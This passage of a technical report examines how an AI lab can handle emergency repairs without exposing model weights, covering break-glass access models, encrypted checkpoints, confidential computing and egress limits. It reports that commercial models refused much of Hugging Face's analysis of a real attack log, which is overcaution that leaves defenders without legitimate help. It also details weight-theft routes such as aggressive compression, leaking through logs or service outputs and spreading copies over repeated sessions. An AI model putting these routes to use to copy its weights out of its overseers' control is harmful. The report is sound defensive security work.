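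Failing storage is the hardest case because the urgent step is to copy the weights. In the main phase of its run, Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours. If the lab did the same and lost only the newest checkpoint, it would repeat about 2.2 hours of training, worth $160,000. Waiting, which costs $36,000, is reasonable if the disks are likely to last that long. If the older checkpoints are on the same failing disks, the lab could lose the whole run, and the engineer should probably start copying the encrypted files to storage the custodians control while she waits for someone to answer.

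### Evidence that commercial models refused to process

Access to the logs doesn't help much if responders can't analyse them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous system of AI agents. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company's security team first tried to analyse with commercial AI models hosted by their providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reports that they refused a large part of the work.

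Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The team finished in hours what it says would usually take days, without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider could not check whether the logs came from a genuine victim. OpenMined is promoting its own technology as the solution, but its explanation fits Hugging Face's account.

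Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident. An AI lab has a further reason to do so, because the logs of an attack on its weight storage may contain the keys that decrypt the weights. The lab shouldn't send those logs to another company, even if that company's model would accept them. If the lab plans to use one of its own models, it should first test that model on the logs of an old attack, since it may also refuse.

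## Repairing a cluster without exposing the weights

Before anything breaks, the lab can separate the rights an engineer needs for a repair from access to the weights. This leaves fewer ways to reach the weights during a repair, so an override can expose less.

### Where the weights are readable

A running model's weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory. They also pass through host memory, the ordinary memory of the machine that houses the GPUs, when a program loads or saves them. Encrypting disks and network links doesn't protect the weights in either place. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out that, despite such encryption, a cloud provider can still read the memory of its customers' running virtual machines.

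Checkpoints on the storage servers are another complete copy. Memory dumps are easier to overlook. When a program crashes, the operating system can save the contents of its memory to a file so that engineers can find the cause, and that file includes any weights the program held. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

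How much of the weights one machine exposes depends on what it is doing. A machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs has about 1.46 terabytes of usable GPU memory, too little for the lab's 2 terabytes of weights. But companies often serve models at reduced precision, and at one byte per parameter the whole model fits on one machine, where an administrator can copy all of it.

Training software usually spreads the weights over many machines. With 32 machines, each holds about 63 gigabytes, or 3%. An administrator can still read the entire checkpoint, however, by using the credentials that every machine needs to load checkpoints after a restart. The lab can restrict each machine's credentials to its own part, but the parts change whenever a job restarts on a different number of machines.

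### Repairs without a login

A shell is a login that accepts any command. The lab can replace it with a broker, a program that accepts only commands from a fixed list. For example, an engineer sends the broker a request to reset GPU 3 on machine 412, and the broker runs the command and records it, so she never gets a session in which she could read memory.

Google uses such a list for Private AI Compute, a service that processes data from users' phones. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues at the consultancy NCC Group reviewed the service for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). While the service runs, strict rules limit which administrative commands staff may use. A looser set applies during repairs, but according to Google, a machine can switch to it only through a fresh installation and cannot reach user data while using it. The consultants found the rules reasonable but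 did not check how Google had implemented them.

A broker restricts an engineer only as much as the commands on its list do. A command that installs any driver she supplies effectively gives her a shell, and so does one that runs a "diagnostic script" from a folder she can write to. The list also covers only the faults somebody foresaw, so the lab will sometimes need to add a command in a hurry.

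Replacing a faulty machine avoids many of those cases. The lab's software can take the machine out of service and restart the job on a spare, and NVIDIA notes that a cluster's operator can do this without seeing the weights. Twenty spare machines, 1% of the cluster, would cost about $6.3 million a year at the earlier price of $4.50 per GPU-hour, though the lab probably needs spares anyway to keep its runs going.

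Before a technician opens the faulty machine, the lab has to cut its power, which clears the weights from memory, and wipe or destroy any local disk that held a copy. Replacing the machine doesn't fix software bugs, which move with the job to the new one, and after a break-in it destroys the evidence. According to NVIDIA, its newest generation of hardware, Rubin, is ramping into full production in 2026 and can test itself without downtime. This may reduce the number of machines that need replacing.

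### Checkpoints whose keys stay elsewhere

If the lab encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys on a separate system, the engineer whose disks are failing can copy the checkpoint without exposing the model. The copy would still be an override, but a much less dangerous one.

Encryption also makes the cleanup easier. If each checkpoint has its own key, the lab can make every forgotten copy of an old checkpoint unreadable by destroying the key. But accidentally losing a key also makes a checkpoint unrecoverable, so the lab must back up its keys and protect the backups as carefully as the originals.

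The key has to reach a machine that runs the model, where an administrator can take it from memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes releasing the key only to machines that pass attestation, a check in which the hardware signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded. A machine running modified software fails the check.

Attestation leaves the people who run the key service with a lot of power. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its technology does not stop, which is a reason to require several custodians to act together. The tools for encrypting model files and releasing keys after attestation are available in 2026, but a lab still has to decide which software versions may receive a key, and for research code those versions change constantly.

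### Crash dumps and logs

The simplest way to handle memory dumps is to turn them off. Google has done this for the programs that handle user data in Private AI Compute. Anderson and colleagues watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three of these programs, and no dump appeared. But the crash tool still displayed the programs' error output, which would include any sensitive data that a programmer had written code to print there. Google replied that its logging software removes all variable text in contexts that handle user data, but conceded that it could not rule out bugs in this process.

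The lab could still collect memory dumps but leave out the regions that hold the weights. Engineers would still see which functions were running and how much memory each used. This fails if a program has temporarily copied some weights to a region that nobody marked for exclusion. That is likely enough that dumps should still go to a server with restricted access.

A day's training logs can take up more space than the lab's model, so a thief who controls one program could write the weights into the logs and collect them from the log server. Giving every responder the logs immediately, as the previous section advises, is therefore safe only if the logs can't carry much hidden data.

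Google limits this channel in Encrypted Zone, a system for running programs that their operators can't inspect. A program may export only measurements that a written policy names in advance, with a limited range of labels, and the system strips out everything else. Suppose each of the lab's 2,000 machines exports 100 four-byte measurements every ten seconds, for a total of about 7 gigabytes a day. A thief who replaced all of these measurements with pieces of the weights would need more than nine months to get the whole model out, and the lab's monitoring would show meaningless values throughout.

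The drawback is that engineers lose free-form error messages, which they often need to diagnose a new kind of fault. Encrypted Zone is still a developer preview, and its programs can currently write ordinary error output without any filter. Google plans either to remove that output in the production release or to make reading it a visible "break glass" event. The second option would be a good compromise for the lab, since the override would expose one program's error text but not its memory.

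### Confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps a program's memory unreadable to the machine's administrators. On current servers, an Intel or AMD processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's administrators never hold. Nvidia's GPUs extend this protection to their own memory, the link between processor and GPU, and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

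In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with confidential computing on and off on one machine with eight B200s. Serving models was about 1–3% slower on well-configured software, but 30–40% slower on stock software in some configurations. Training took 10–13% longer at ordinary precision and 24% longer in a lower-precision format. The extra time goes into encrypting traffic between GPUs, and the calculations run at full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security worked. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor.

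If the lab's 54-day run on 16,000 GPUs took 10–13% longer, it would cost an extra $9–12 million at $72,000 an hour. That is more than ten times what the lab would lose in a year if every manual repair waited for a second approver.

The overhead of confidential training is probably higher than Asad and Grunseid measured, because they did not test traffic between machines. GPUs normally exchange data with other machines directly over the network, but confidential mode blocks this on the hardware they tested. The data has to pass through the CPUs on both sides, at a measured rate of about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU, while many training clusters give each GPU a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. A standard for connecting devices securely should eventually let GPUs exchange data directly in confidential mode, but the tested hardware and drivers didn't support it yet.

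By late 2026, confidential computing covers three generations of Nvidia GPUs and runs at up to 98% of normal performance, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 GPUs in one protected unit. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would have it from the second half of the year. A run on 16,000 GPUs would still span 223 such units. Confidential computing is ready to use for a model served from one rack, but a lab training across a whole cluster would have to measure the performance loss itself.

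The protection also doesn't stop an engineer with a login inside the protected virtual machine from reading the weights there. Vendors designed it so that cloud customers need not trust the cloud's staff, but the lab is both customer and operator. The lab therefore has to remove that login too, and it must trust whoever builds the software image. NVIDIA's list of remaining threats includes a malicious image, flaws in the program that serves the model, side channels (information that leaks through timing or power use) and physical attacks.

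In 2025 researchers published two attacks that extract secrets from protected memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) stresses that both require installing a device inside the machine, so guarded data centres are better protected than most places. But a technician replacing memory modules has the access these attacks need. Dozens of machines need repair each month, so the lab should have a second person present during repairs and inspect each machine before it receives keys again.

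### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued early on that egress limits suit model weights unusually well because the weights are very large files. Stolen emails or source code would fit through almost any limit that still let people work.

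The lab's 2 terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits, which take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to transfer at 100 megabits a second. At 10 gigabits a second, they take about 27 minutes. A one-hour session at the lower rate can transfer at most 45 gigabytes, about 2% of the weights. The table repeats the calculation for smaller files.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 100 Mb/s | Time at 10 Gb/s | Share in one hour at 100 Mb/s |
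|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 44 hours | 27 minutes | 2% |
| Compressed without loss, 22% smaller | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 21 minutes | 3% |
| 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 11 hours | 7 minutes | 9% |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 3.2 hours | 2 minutes | 31% |
| 0.1 bits per parameter | 12.5 GB | 17 minutes | 10 seconds | All |
| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 40 GB | 53 minutes | 32 seconds | All |

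The second row uses the best case from Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a lossless compression system that makes weights 15–22% smaller. Many companies already serve models at four bits per parameter.

The rows for 1.15 and 0.1 bits come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). A thief doesn't need the compressed file to run efficiently, so he can compress it much further than a company would, then repair the damage with a little more training. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on a standard test of knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9% at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14.

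The results on larger models are less clear. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits, but it received far less repair training. The 0.1-bit figure comes from a model with 70 billion parameters, and it shows only that the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, because nobody ran the resulting model. The lab can treat 144 gigabytes as a size a capable thief might reach, and 12.5 gigabytes as a warning not to rely on a thin margin. Compressing the weights also requires running computations on a machine that can read them, so a thief limited to brokered commands would have trouble doing it.

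The small model in the last row needs no compression. A limit that protects the lab's main model gives almost no protection to a smaller model on the same cluster, and the smaller model may still be valuable.

Repeated sessions weaken the limit further. A thief could take the full weights in 45 one-hour sessions. The lab's 52 overrides in a month, at two hours each and 100 megabits a second, could transfer 4.7 terabytes, more than twice the size of the model. The cap therefore has to apply to the month's total across everyone who uses the path, and an alarm has to go off well before that total is large enough to be useful to a thief.

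An engineer typing commands and reading their output also needs far less than 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second, a two-hour session can transfer at most 900 megabytes. Copying the full weights would take 185 days of continuous transfer, and copying the 144-gigabyte version would take 13 days.

Pieces stolen in different sessions fit together only if they come from the same version of the weights. A training run changes its weights at every step, so a saved checkpoint, which stays the same, is the better target. Brown and colleagues tried rearranging a model's weights at intervals so that stolen pieces wouldn't match, without changing the model's behavior. They could easily undo this for one layer but found it much harder for a whole model. They also tested forensic watermarks, which are small changes to the weights that record when and where a copy was made. The marks survived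 ordinary further training, but nobody tried to remove them deliberately. The lab could mark any decrypted copy an override produces, which would help trace a theft but not prevent it.

On servers that answer customers, the cap on outgoing data has to leave room for the answers. In a discussion of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, one participant estimated that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model, so a limit alone would delay a thief by about a day. Another objected that somebody would notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. A thief who wants to leave customers undisturbed can use only the spare capacity. If a service normally sends 1 terabyte a day and the cap is 20% higher, stealing the lab's 2 terabytes of weights would take ten days.

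The kind of output also affects how fast weights can leak. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who hides pieces of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in a public service's answers to 200,000 fake accounts. They estimate that a text-only service would take 6,000 days to leak the full weights and 188 days to leak a version compressed 32-fold. If each user also received one image a day, those times would fall to 118 days and less than four days.

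An egress limit doesn't stop copying within the cluster or a technician who leaves with a drive. It can also delay a legitimate rescue, because a lab that has to move its last good checkpoint to another site won't want to wait 44 hours. The lab could provide a separate fast route that accepts only encrypted files and leads only to storage the custodians control. It would then never need to lift the limit on the emergency path.

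### Designs with no override

Apple rejects emergency overrides for Private Cloud Compute, the AI servers it introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* acknowledges that break-glass interfaces may have well-designed access controls, but calls it "exceptionally difficult to place enforceable limits on them while they're in active use". An administrator backing up a failing server may accidentally copy users' data, and the existence of these interfaces leads criminals to seek administrators' credentials.

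Apple's servers have no remote shell, debugging tools or general logging system, and nobody can load extra software while they run. Only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified and reviewed beforehand can leave a machine. These restrictions also apply during outages.

Other companies have taken the same approach to serving models. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says Mantle, the engine behind Amazon's Bedrock AI service, gives Amazon's operators no technical means to reach customers' data and is administered through automation and restricted interfaces. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* now says all Bedrock models benefit from this design. Google says administrators cannot get into workloads on the hardened version of its own AI chips.

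Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running the service on Google's cloud with Nvidia GPUs under the same rule. Apple says that it does not rely on confidential computing alone there, and that it would add the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview period.

All of these promises concern customers' data. The lack of a shell also protects weights on the serving machines, but not a checkpoint on a storage server or a copy on a researcher's laptop.

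These designs also leave a way in, because somebody can change the software. Apple's machines run whatever code Apple signs. Apple publishes a record of every production version so outsiders can check it, and phones won't send data to a machine running anything else. Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google's system protects users well against a malicious insider, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. A lab that protects its own weights has no outside users checking its software, so it depends on its own reviewers.

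An engineer who urgently needs information that the logs omit would therefore have to write a diagnostic version of the software and get it approved. If the lab lets urgent versions skip review, it recreates the override in a worse form, because one bad version can run on every machine.

### Serving and training

For serving, the drawbacks of these designs are usually acceptable. Hundreds of machines do the same job, so when one fails, the others take its requests while software reinstalls the failed machine. Recovery is somewhat slower because the reinstalled machine has to pass attestation and load the weights again. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study that found switching models was faster without confidential computing. The software changes at planned intervals, so there is time to review each version. Apple's machines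 also keep nothing after they answer a request, and a restart loses no work.

Training differs on each of these points. One job runs on all the machines, and its purpose is to produce weights that will be kept. The code changes often, as the requested restarts at ByteDance showed. Investigating a numerical error can already take days, and confidential mode disables the GPU profiling tools that show where a program spends its time. If writing, reviewing and deploying a diagnostic version takes four hours while all 16,000 GPUs sit idle, the lab loses $288,000.

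Researchers pose a further difficulty because they write code that runs on the weights. Removing shell access doesn't stop a researcher from submitting a job that saves the weights somewhere else. The lab would have to restrict what jobs can read and where they can write, and divide the research among people who can't see each other's work. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartments of government secrecy programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and she considers building a radically simpler training system an unsolved engineering problem.

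The lab could reasonably ban overrides on its serving machines and be less strict with training. During a large run it could use brokered commands, spare machines, encrypted checkpoints and filtered logs, and test new diagnostic tools on small models whose theft would matter less. These measures would still leave a few faults unsolved, such as corruption that appears only when all 16,000 GPUs run together and that existing tools can't find. For those it should probably keep an override that opens a single machine holding 3% of the weights in memory, with no credentials for the full checkpoint and a connection capped at 1 megabit a second.

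## Writing the override into roles and separation-of-duty rules

The lab now has a short list of overrides it wants to keep, including one that gives access to a training machine holding 3% of the weights. It could keep these overrides outside the regular policy by using sealed emergency accounts, but researchers have found ways to write them into the policy itself, which lets the lab work out in advance who can override what.

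### A third answer besides grant and deny

Role-based access control normally either grants or denies a request. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added a third outcome to NIST's role model, in which the user may "break the glass" and the application asks whether she wants to. Existing software, apart from the component that makes access decisions, needs no major changes.

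Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, her doctoral thesis, gives the details. The system stores a variable, BTG, which is false until somebody breaks the glass. The answer to a request then depends on the role, the operation and the object:

- **grant**, if a rule gives the role this permission outright, or gives it once the glass is broken and BTG is true
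- **may break the glass**, if BTG is false and a rule lets the role break the glass for this operation
- **deny**, in all other cases

Suppose the infrastructure role may copy a checkpoint only when the break-the-glass variable, BTG, is true. When an engineer in that role asks to copy it, the system tells her that she may break the glass. She confirms and gives a reason. The system then notifies her manager, writes a log entry and sets BTG to true. When she repeats her request, the system grants it.

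The thesis separates the right to break the glass from the right to use what is behind it, so one role can open the way for another. For example, one guest can break the glass on a hotel fire door and let everyone leave. BTG becomes false again after a set time or number of accesses, or when somebody with permission resets it.

In Ferreira's examples, break-the-glass (BTG) access applies to some combination of role, operation, object and period, but never to a named person. If one engineer at the lab breaks the glass for the infrastructure role, everyone else in that role can get in too until BTG resets. In her sample policy, breaking the glass triggers a notification and an audit entry, but later reads by the same role trigger neither. A thief who had taken over another infrastructure engineer's account could wait for a real emergency and read the files without adding to the override's record.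 The lab should tie BTG to one person and log every read.

Ferreira built a prototype for student records in which lecturers could break the glass to read pages reserved for professors. The prototype showed that the model can be implemented with existing access-control software.

### Loosening the rules one level at a time

A single broken-glass variable doesn't indicate how far the lab has departed from its normal rules. Brucker and Petritsch handle this by ordering whole policies from strict to loose. Policy p refines policy q, written p ⊑ q, if q allows every sequence of actions that p allows. In other words, p is at least as strict as q. An emergency level is any policy looser than the regular one:

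emergency levels = { p : regular ⊑ p and p ≠ regular }

The regular policy is always active. Staff switch the levels on and off, and a separate policy controls who may do so. The system tries the regular policy first and then the active levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. It grants the request under the first one that allows it and applies that policy's duties, such as extra logging or asking the user to confirm.

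Suppose level 1 lets an engineer copy encrypted checkpoint files, and level 2 also lets her log in to a machine with weights loaded. If both are active and she copies encrypted files, the system grants the copy through level 1. She takes on level 2's duties only if she logs in to the machine. An all-powerful emergency account doesn't allow this distinction.

Each level only adds permissions, so switching one on never removes access that staff already had. The method also works with XACML, a standard language for access policies, without extending the language.

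If the system can't carry out a duty, such as logging, it must refuse the request. A fault that takes down both the checkpoint storage and the log server would block the rescue unless the system can write the log elsewhere. If two levels are equally far from the regular policy and have different duties, the software's designers decide which duties apply. The lab can avoid such ties by arranging its levels in a single chain, each allowing everything the previous one does.

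Brucker and Petritsch note that some emergencies call for stricter rules. For these, they suggest adding a second set of policies and granting access only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy forbids it. A suspected theft of model weights is one such emergency, since the lab then wants fewer people to have access to them.

### Breaking a separation of duty

Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck (2013), in *Generic Support for RBAC Break-Glass Policies in Process-Aware Information Systems*, point out that Brucker and Petritsch's approach does not consider dynamic separation of duty. Their own model covers both static and dynamic separation of duty, which they call "mutual exclusion". It describes work as processes made up of tasks. At the lab, copying a checkpoint is a process whose tasks are requesting, approving and running the copy.

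Roles own tasks in the usual way. The model adds two kinds of override assignment:

- bbr(role) is the set of tasks that the role's members may do by override.
- bbs(person) is the set of tasks that a named person may do by override, for cases where only some members of a role have the necessary skill.

When somebody does a task by override, the model marks that task as "broken", and with it the whole run of the process.

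#### Static and dynamic exclusions

The lab's ban on holding both the infrastructure and custodian roles is static. It applies to every copy, and it takes effect when the lab assigns roles, long before anyone requests anything. As a result, no infrastructure engineer owns the task of approving copies. Lifting the ban for one night would achieve nothing, because the engineers would still lack the permission. The lab has to grant it explicitly, for example to the shift leads, who belong to the infrastructure team:

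bbr(shift lead) = { approve a copy }

The lab's rule against approving one's own code changes is a dynamic separation-of-duty rule. An engineer is already assigned both to write and to approve changes, so the lab has judged her competent to do both. The override only has to suspend the ban for one change, without assigning her anything new.

Someone checking the policy can read the list of people who may override a static exclusion, because somebody had to write it, but there may be no such list for a dynamic exclusion. If 40 engineers can both write and approve changes, all 40 may be able to approve their own changes in an emergency, even though none of them is listed in an override assignment.

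#### Why nobody may hold a task both ways

The model forbids any role to own a task both normally and by override:

town⁻¹(t) ∩ btown⁻¹(t) = ∅

Here town⁻¹(t) is the set of roles that normally own task t, btown⁻¹(t) is the set that own it by override, and the formula requires that the two sets share no role. Similar rules apply to individual people. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck want users to choose an override knowingly, so the system has to keep overrides separate from ordinary work.

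The rule also keeps the records usable. In the model, a task counts as broken if the person who did it holds it by override. If a custodian also held an override for approving copies, each of her routine approvals would count as broken and need a review, and the real overrides would be hard to find among them.

Inheritance makes this rule easy to violate by accident. In the model, a senior role inherits the override tasks of the junior roles below it. If a hospital lets junior doctors confirm treatments by override, and senior doctors inherit from the junior role, the senior doctors hold that task both as a regular task and as an override. The hospital can avoid this by giving the override to named junior doctors, or to a separate on-call role that no other role inherits from.

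#### Why every broken process needs a review

The model requires a review of all the broken tasks in every broken run of a process. The system never checks whether there was an emergency. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck (2014) state in a longer version of the work, *Model-driven specification and enforcement of RBAC break-glass policies for process-aware information systems*, that anyone with an override may use it whenever it seems suitable. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether the override was justified. The reviewer needs to see the whole process, because separation-of-duty rules apply to combinations of tasks. For example, an approval may look fine until the reviewer sees that the same person requested the copy.

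The formal rules have three gaps that a lab would need to close:

- **Some overrides may escape review.** Under the 2013 definition, a task is broken only if the person who did it holds it through bbr or bbs. An engineer who approves her own code change owns the task normally, so the definition does not mark it as broken. The software described in 2014 appears to fix this by marking every task that it allocates through the override.
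- **An override suspends every exclusion on the task.** The condition that replaces the separation of duty says that the two people are different or the same, which is always true. A shift lead who may approve copies by override could therefore approve a copy that she requested herself.
- **The review may never finish.** The formula requires only that a review process exist. It does not require anyone to complete it, or the reviewer to be a different person. The 2014 paper's hospital example does use a doctor who was not involved in the treatment.

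Wainer and colleagues' W-RBAC, an older model that Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck mention, would help with the second gap. It gives each constraint a priority, and a role's right to override constraints depends on the role's level of responsibility. The lab can go further and make some rules impossible for any role to override.

### Deliberate use and review don't prevent abuse

Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck argue that their model prevents abuse because nobody can use an override by accident and every process that uses one is reviewed. Ruling out accidental use prevents mistakes but not deliberate abuse, and the review may come too late to stop a theft. If someone copied the lab's weights at three in the morning, a reviewer reading the log at nine could identify the person but not undo the theft.

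The two measures make abuse visible, which is weaker than preventing it, and they do so only if the record is complete and the reviewer is independent. Visibility may deter people who expect to face the consequences, but it has less effect on an employee who is about to leave the country or an outsider using a stolen account.

Ferreira similarly claims in her thesis that people who know they are being audited are bound to limit themselves to justifiable access. The Porto log, which she later analysed with colleagues, gives this little support, since outsiders' share of completed accesses did not fall after the warning screen appeared. But many of those accesses may have been justified, so the log doesn't rule out deterrence.

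The 2014 paper's evaluation did not test the claim either. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck collected about 30 processes from an Austrian school centre, redrew those that involved emergencies, and interviewed three members of staff, who found the diagrams easy to understand. In the school's evacuation process, pupils may set off the alarm by override, and an external auditor checks the record afterwards. This is sensible for a school, where a false alarm takes up an hour of lessons.

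Later review is enough at the lab only if an override can do little damage before the review. With the cap of 1 megabit a second, one session is harmless, but back-to-back sessions over a 60-hour weekend without review could transfer 27 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the main model's weights. That loss is tolerable for the main model, but a small model on the same cluster might fit within 27 gigabytes.

### Asking for evidence of an emergency

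A system can also check for an emergency before it opens. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose this for hospital patients who can't give consent. It works as follows:

1. The doctor logs in, identifies the patient by a biometric such as a fingerprint, and connects medical devices that measure heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
2. Fixed rules turn the measurements into one or more emergency states, such as cardiac arrest.
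3. A table lists which categories of medical record are relevant to each state.
4. A separate authority checks the request and signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted categories and an expiry time.
5. The database releases only records in those categories and logs the use of the token.

The doctor doesn't have to type a reason, which avoids the decay in stated reasons seen in Porto and Buenos Aires. The evidence also determines how much she can see. The design relies on the measurements being genuine, and Muslim and Grégoire tested it only in simulations with synthetic data.

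At the lab, the evidence could come from the storage system's monitoring. If the monitoring detects read errors on storage server 14, the authority could sign a two-hour token that only allows copying the encrypted checkpoint files on that server. An engineer with a different purpose would get no token while the disks were healthy.

Unlike a patient's heartbeat, though, a disk fault is easy for an insider to cause. An infrastructure engineer can pull out a drive, and the monitoring will correctly report a failure without showing who caused it. Fixed rules also miss faults that nobody foresaw, which are the ones most likely to need an override. The lab could use evidence to open its least dangerous level of emergency access quickly and have a person judge everything else.

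### Calculating whether an override is needed

Some overrides happen only because the right person didn't answer the phone. Before writing an override for this, the lab can calculate how many absences its normal rules survive. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency policies in access control*, studied requirements of this kind. In the notation of *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (2016), such a requirement is

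res(P, s, d, t)

It holds if, whichever s people are unavailable, the others can still form d separate teams of at most t people, with the members of each team together holding all the permissions in P. A lab that wants to handle two incidents at once would set d to 2.

Copying a checkpoint requires two permissions, one to run the copy and one to approve it. Nobody may hold both, so the lab needs a team of one engineer and one custodian. With E engineers and C custodians, the lab can still form a team after any s absences exactly when s is smaller than both E and C. People who are asleep count as absent, so E and C should count only people on call. If only one custodian is on call, the copy is blocked when that person misses the call.

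Keeping two roles separate through s absences takes s + 1 people in each role, or 2(s + 1) in total, so a lab needs four people on call to survive one absence and six to survive two. With only three, no assignment of permissions can both keep the roles separate and survive an absence, and the lab has to pay for more people on call, accept the delay or write an override. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) makes the general point that a resiliency requirement and other access constraints may be impossible to satisfy together.

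The lab's log had three checkpoint copies in a month, or about 36 a year. If each on-call custodian misses one call in ten, nearly four copies a year would have no approver with one custodian on call. With two, it would be about one copy every three years, if their absences are independent. Their absences often aren't independent, since a broken paging system would make both unreachable.

Someone can also become unavailable partway through the work. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017) distinguishes three kinds of resiliency. In static resiliency, people are absent from the start. In decremental resiliency, they can also drop out along the way, and in dynamic resiliency, they can drop out and return. *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) treats each as a game against an opponent who removes people. In the static game, the opponent removes up to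 a fixed number before the work starts, and the organisation wins if the remaining people can finish it.

Suppose the lab requires the engineer who starts a copy to check the result and delete the leftover files herself. With two engineers on call, if one is absent at the start, the other can do the whole job. But if an engineer drops out after starting, nobody else may finish. More staff wouldn't help, so the lab needs either an override or a less strict rule. Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck call this kind of rule a binding constraint, and their model lets an override reassign the task.

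### The lab's policy

The lab can combine these ideas in a policy with two emergency levels and a lockdown. In Brucker and Petritsch's notation, lockdown ⊑ regular ⊑ level 1 ⊑ level 2.

| Policy | What it allows or forbids | Normal rules that give way | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Engineers repair machines with no weights loaded, and custodians approve copies | None | Ordinary logging |
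| Level 1, sealed copy | The on-call engineer may copy encrypted checkpoint files from failing disks to storage that the custodians control | Approval must come before the copy, and the approver must be a custodian | Call the custodians, log the files and amount of data, keep the copy sealed until somebody else approves it, review |
| Level 2, one machine | The on-call engineer may also log in as administrator to one training machine that holds at most 3% of the weights | Nobody gets administrator rights where weights are loaded | Get another person's approval first, record the session, cap it at 1 megabit a second, end it after two hours, review |
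| Lockdown | Nobody may copy checkpoints or obtain their keys, even under level 1 | None | Alert the security team and the custodians |

The lockdown adapts Brucker and Petritsch's stricter policies so that its denials take precedence over the emergency levels. It leaves level 2 available because responders may need to inspect a machine that an intruder has used. A run that stops during a lockdown can't reload its checkpoint, so a false alarm could leave the cluster idle.

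At both levels, a shift lead may approve in place of a custodian. This breaks the static rule that keeps the infrastructure and custodian roles apart, so the lab has to record it as an override assignment. With two custodians and one shift lead on call, the lab still has an approver if two of the three don't answer. If nobody answers, the engineer can still make the sealed copy, but she can't open a machine.

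Four rules hold at every level:

- The people who request, approve and review an override are three different people.
- Nobody can change or delete the record of an override they used.
- No override gives a person the key to a whole checkpoint.
- No override applies to the machines that serve customers.

The lab must write the first rule so that it applies even to tasks performed under a break-glass override, because Schefer-Wenzl and Strembeck's model would otherwise suspend it. The reviewer need not be available during the emergency, so the rule requires only two people at that time.

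### Checking the rules that may never break

Rules that always refuse can also do damage if the lab gets them wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, tested such rules on five public example policies. One of the researchers and three language models turned sentences of the form "only X may do Y" into rules that always deny everyone else. Depending on the writer, 50% to 70% of these rules refused something the policy allowed.

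The usual cause was that a sentence in one part of a policy restricted access that a rule elsewhere granted. If the organisations had used the writers' full sets of rules without checking them, those rules would have blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies allowed.

The lab could easily make the same mistake. If somebody shortened the third rule to "only custodians may use checkpoint keys", it would block the program that reloads a checkpoint after a restart, which also needs the key, under a different rule. The next hardware fault would then stop the training run, and the lab couldn't restart it.

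To find cases where a new rule blocks something the regular policy allows, the lab can list every combination of role, action and type of data and check each one against both. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati did this for policies with up to 794,250 combinations, and the lab's policy would probably have far fewer. The list would also show which rules never apply. For example, the rule "nobody who holds both roles may approve a copy" has no effect because nobody at the lab holds both roles, so it would not stop a shift lead from approving her own copy by override.

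## Deciding who can open the emergency path and making sure it opens

The lab's policy sets who may override which rule, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't log in or can't find a required second person.

### Sealed accounts and just-in-time elevation

The lab can prepare for a login failure by creating an emergency account in advance and keeping its credentials in a safe. It can also use just-in-time elevation, which raises an engineer's own permissions for an hour or two.

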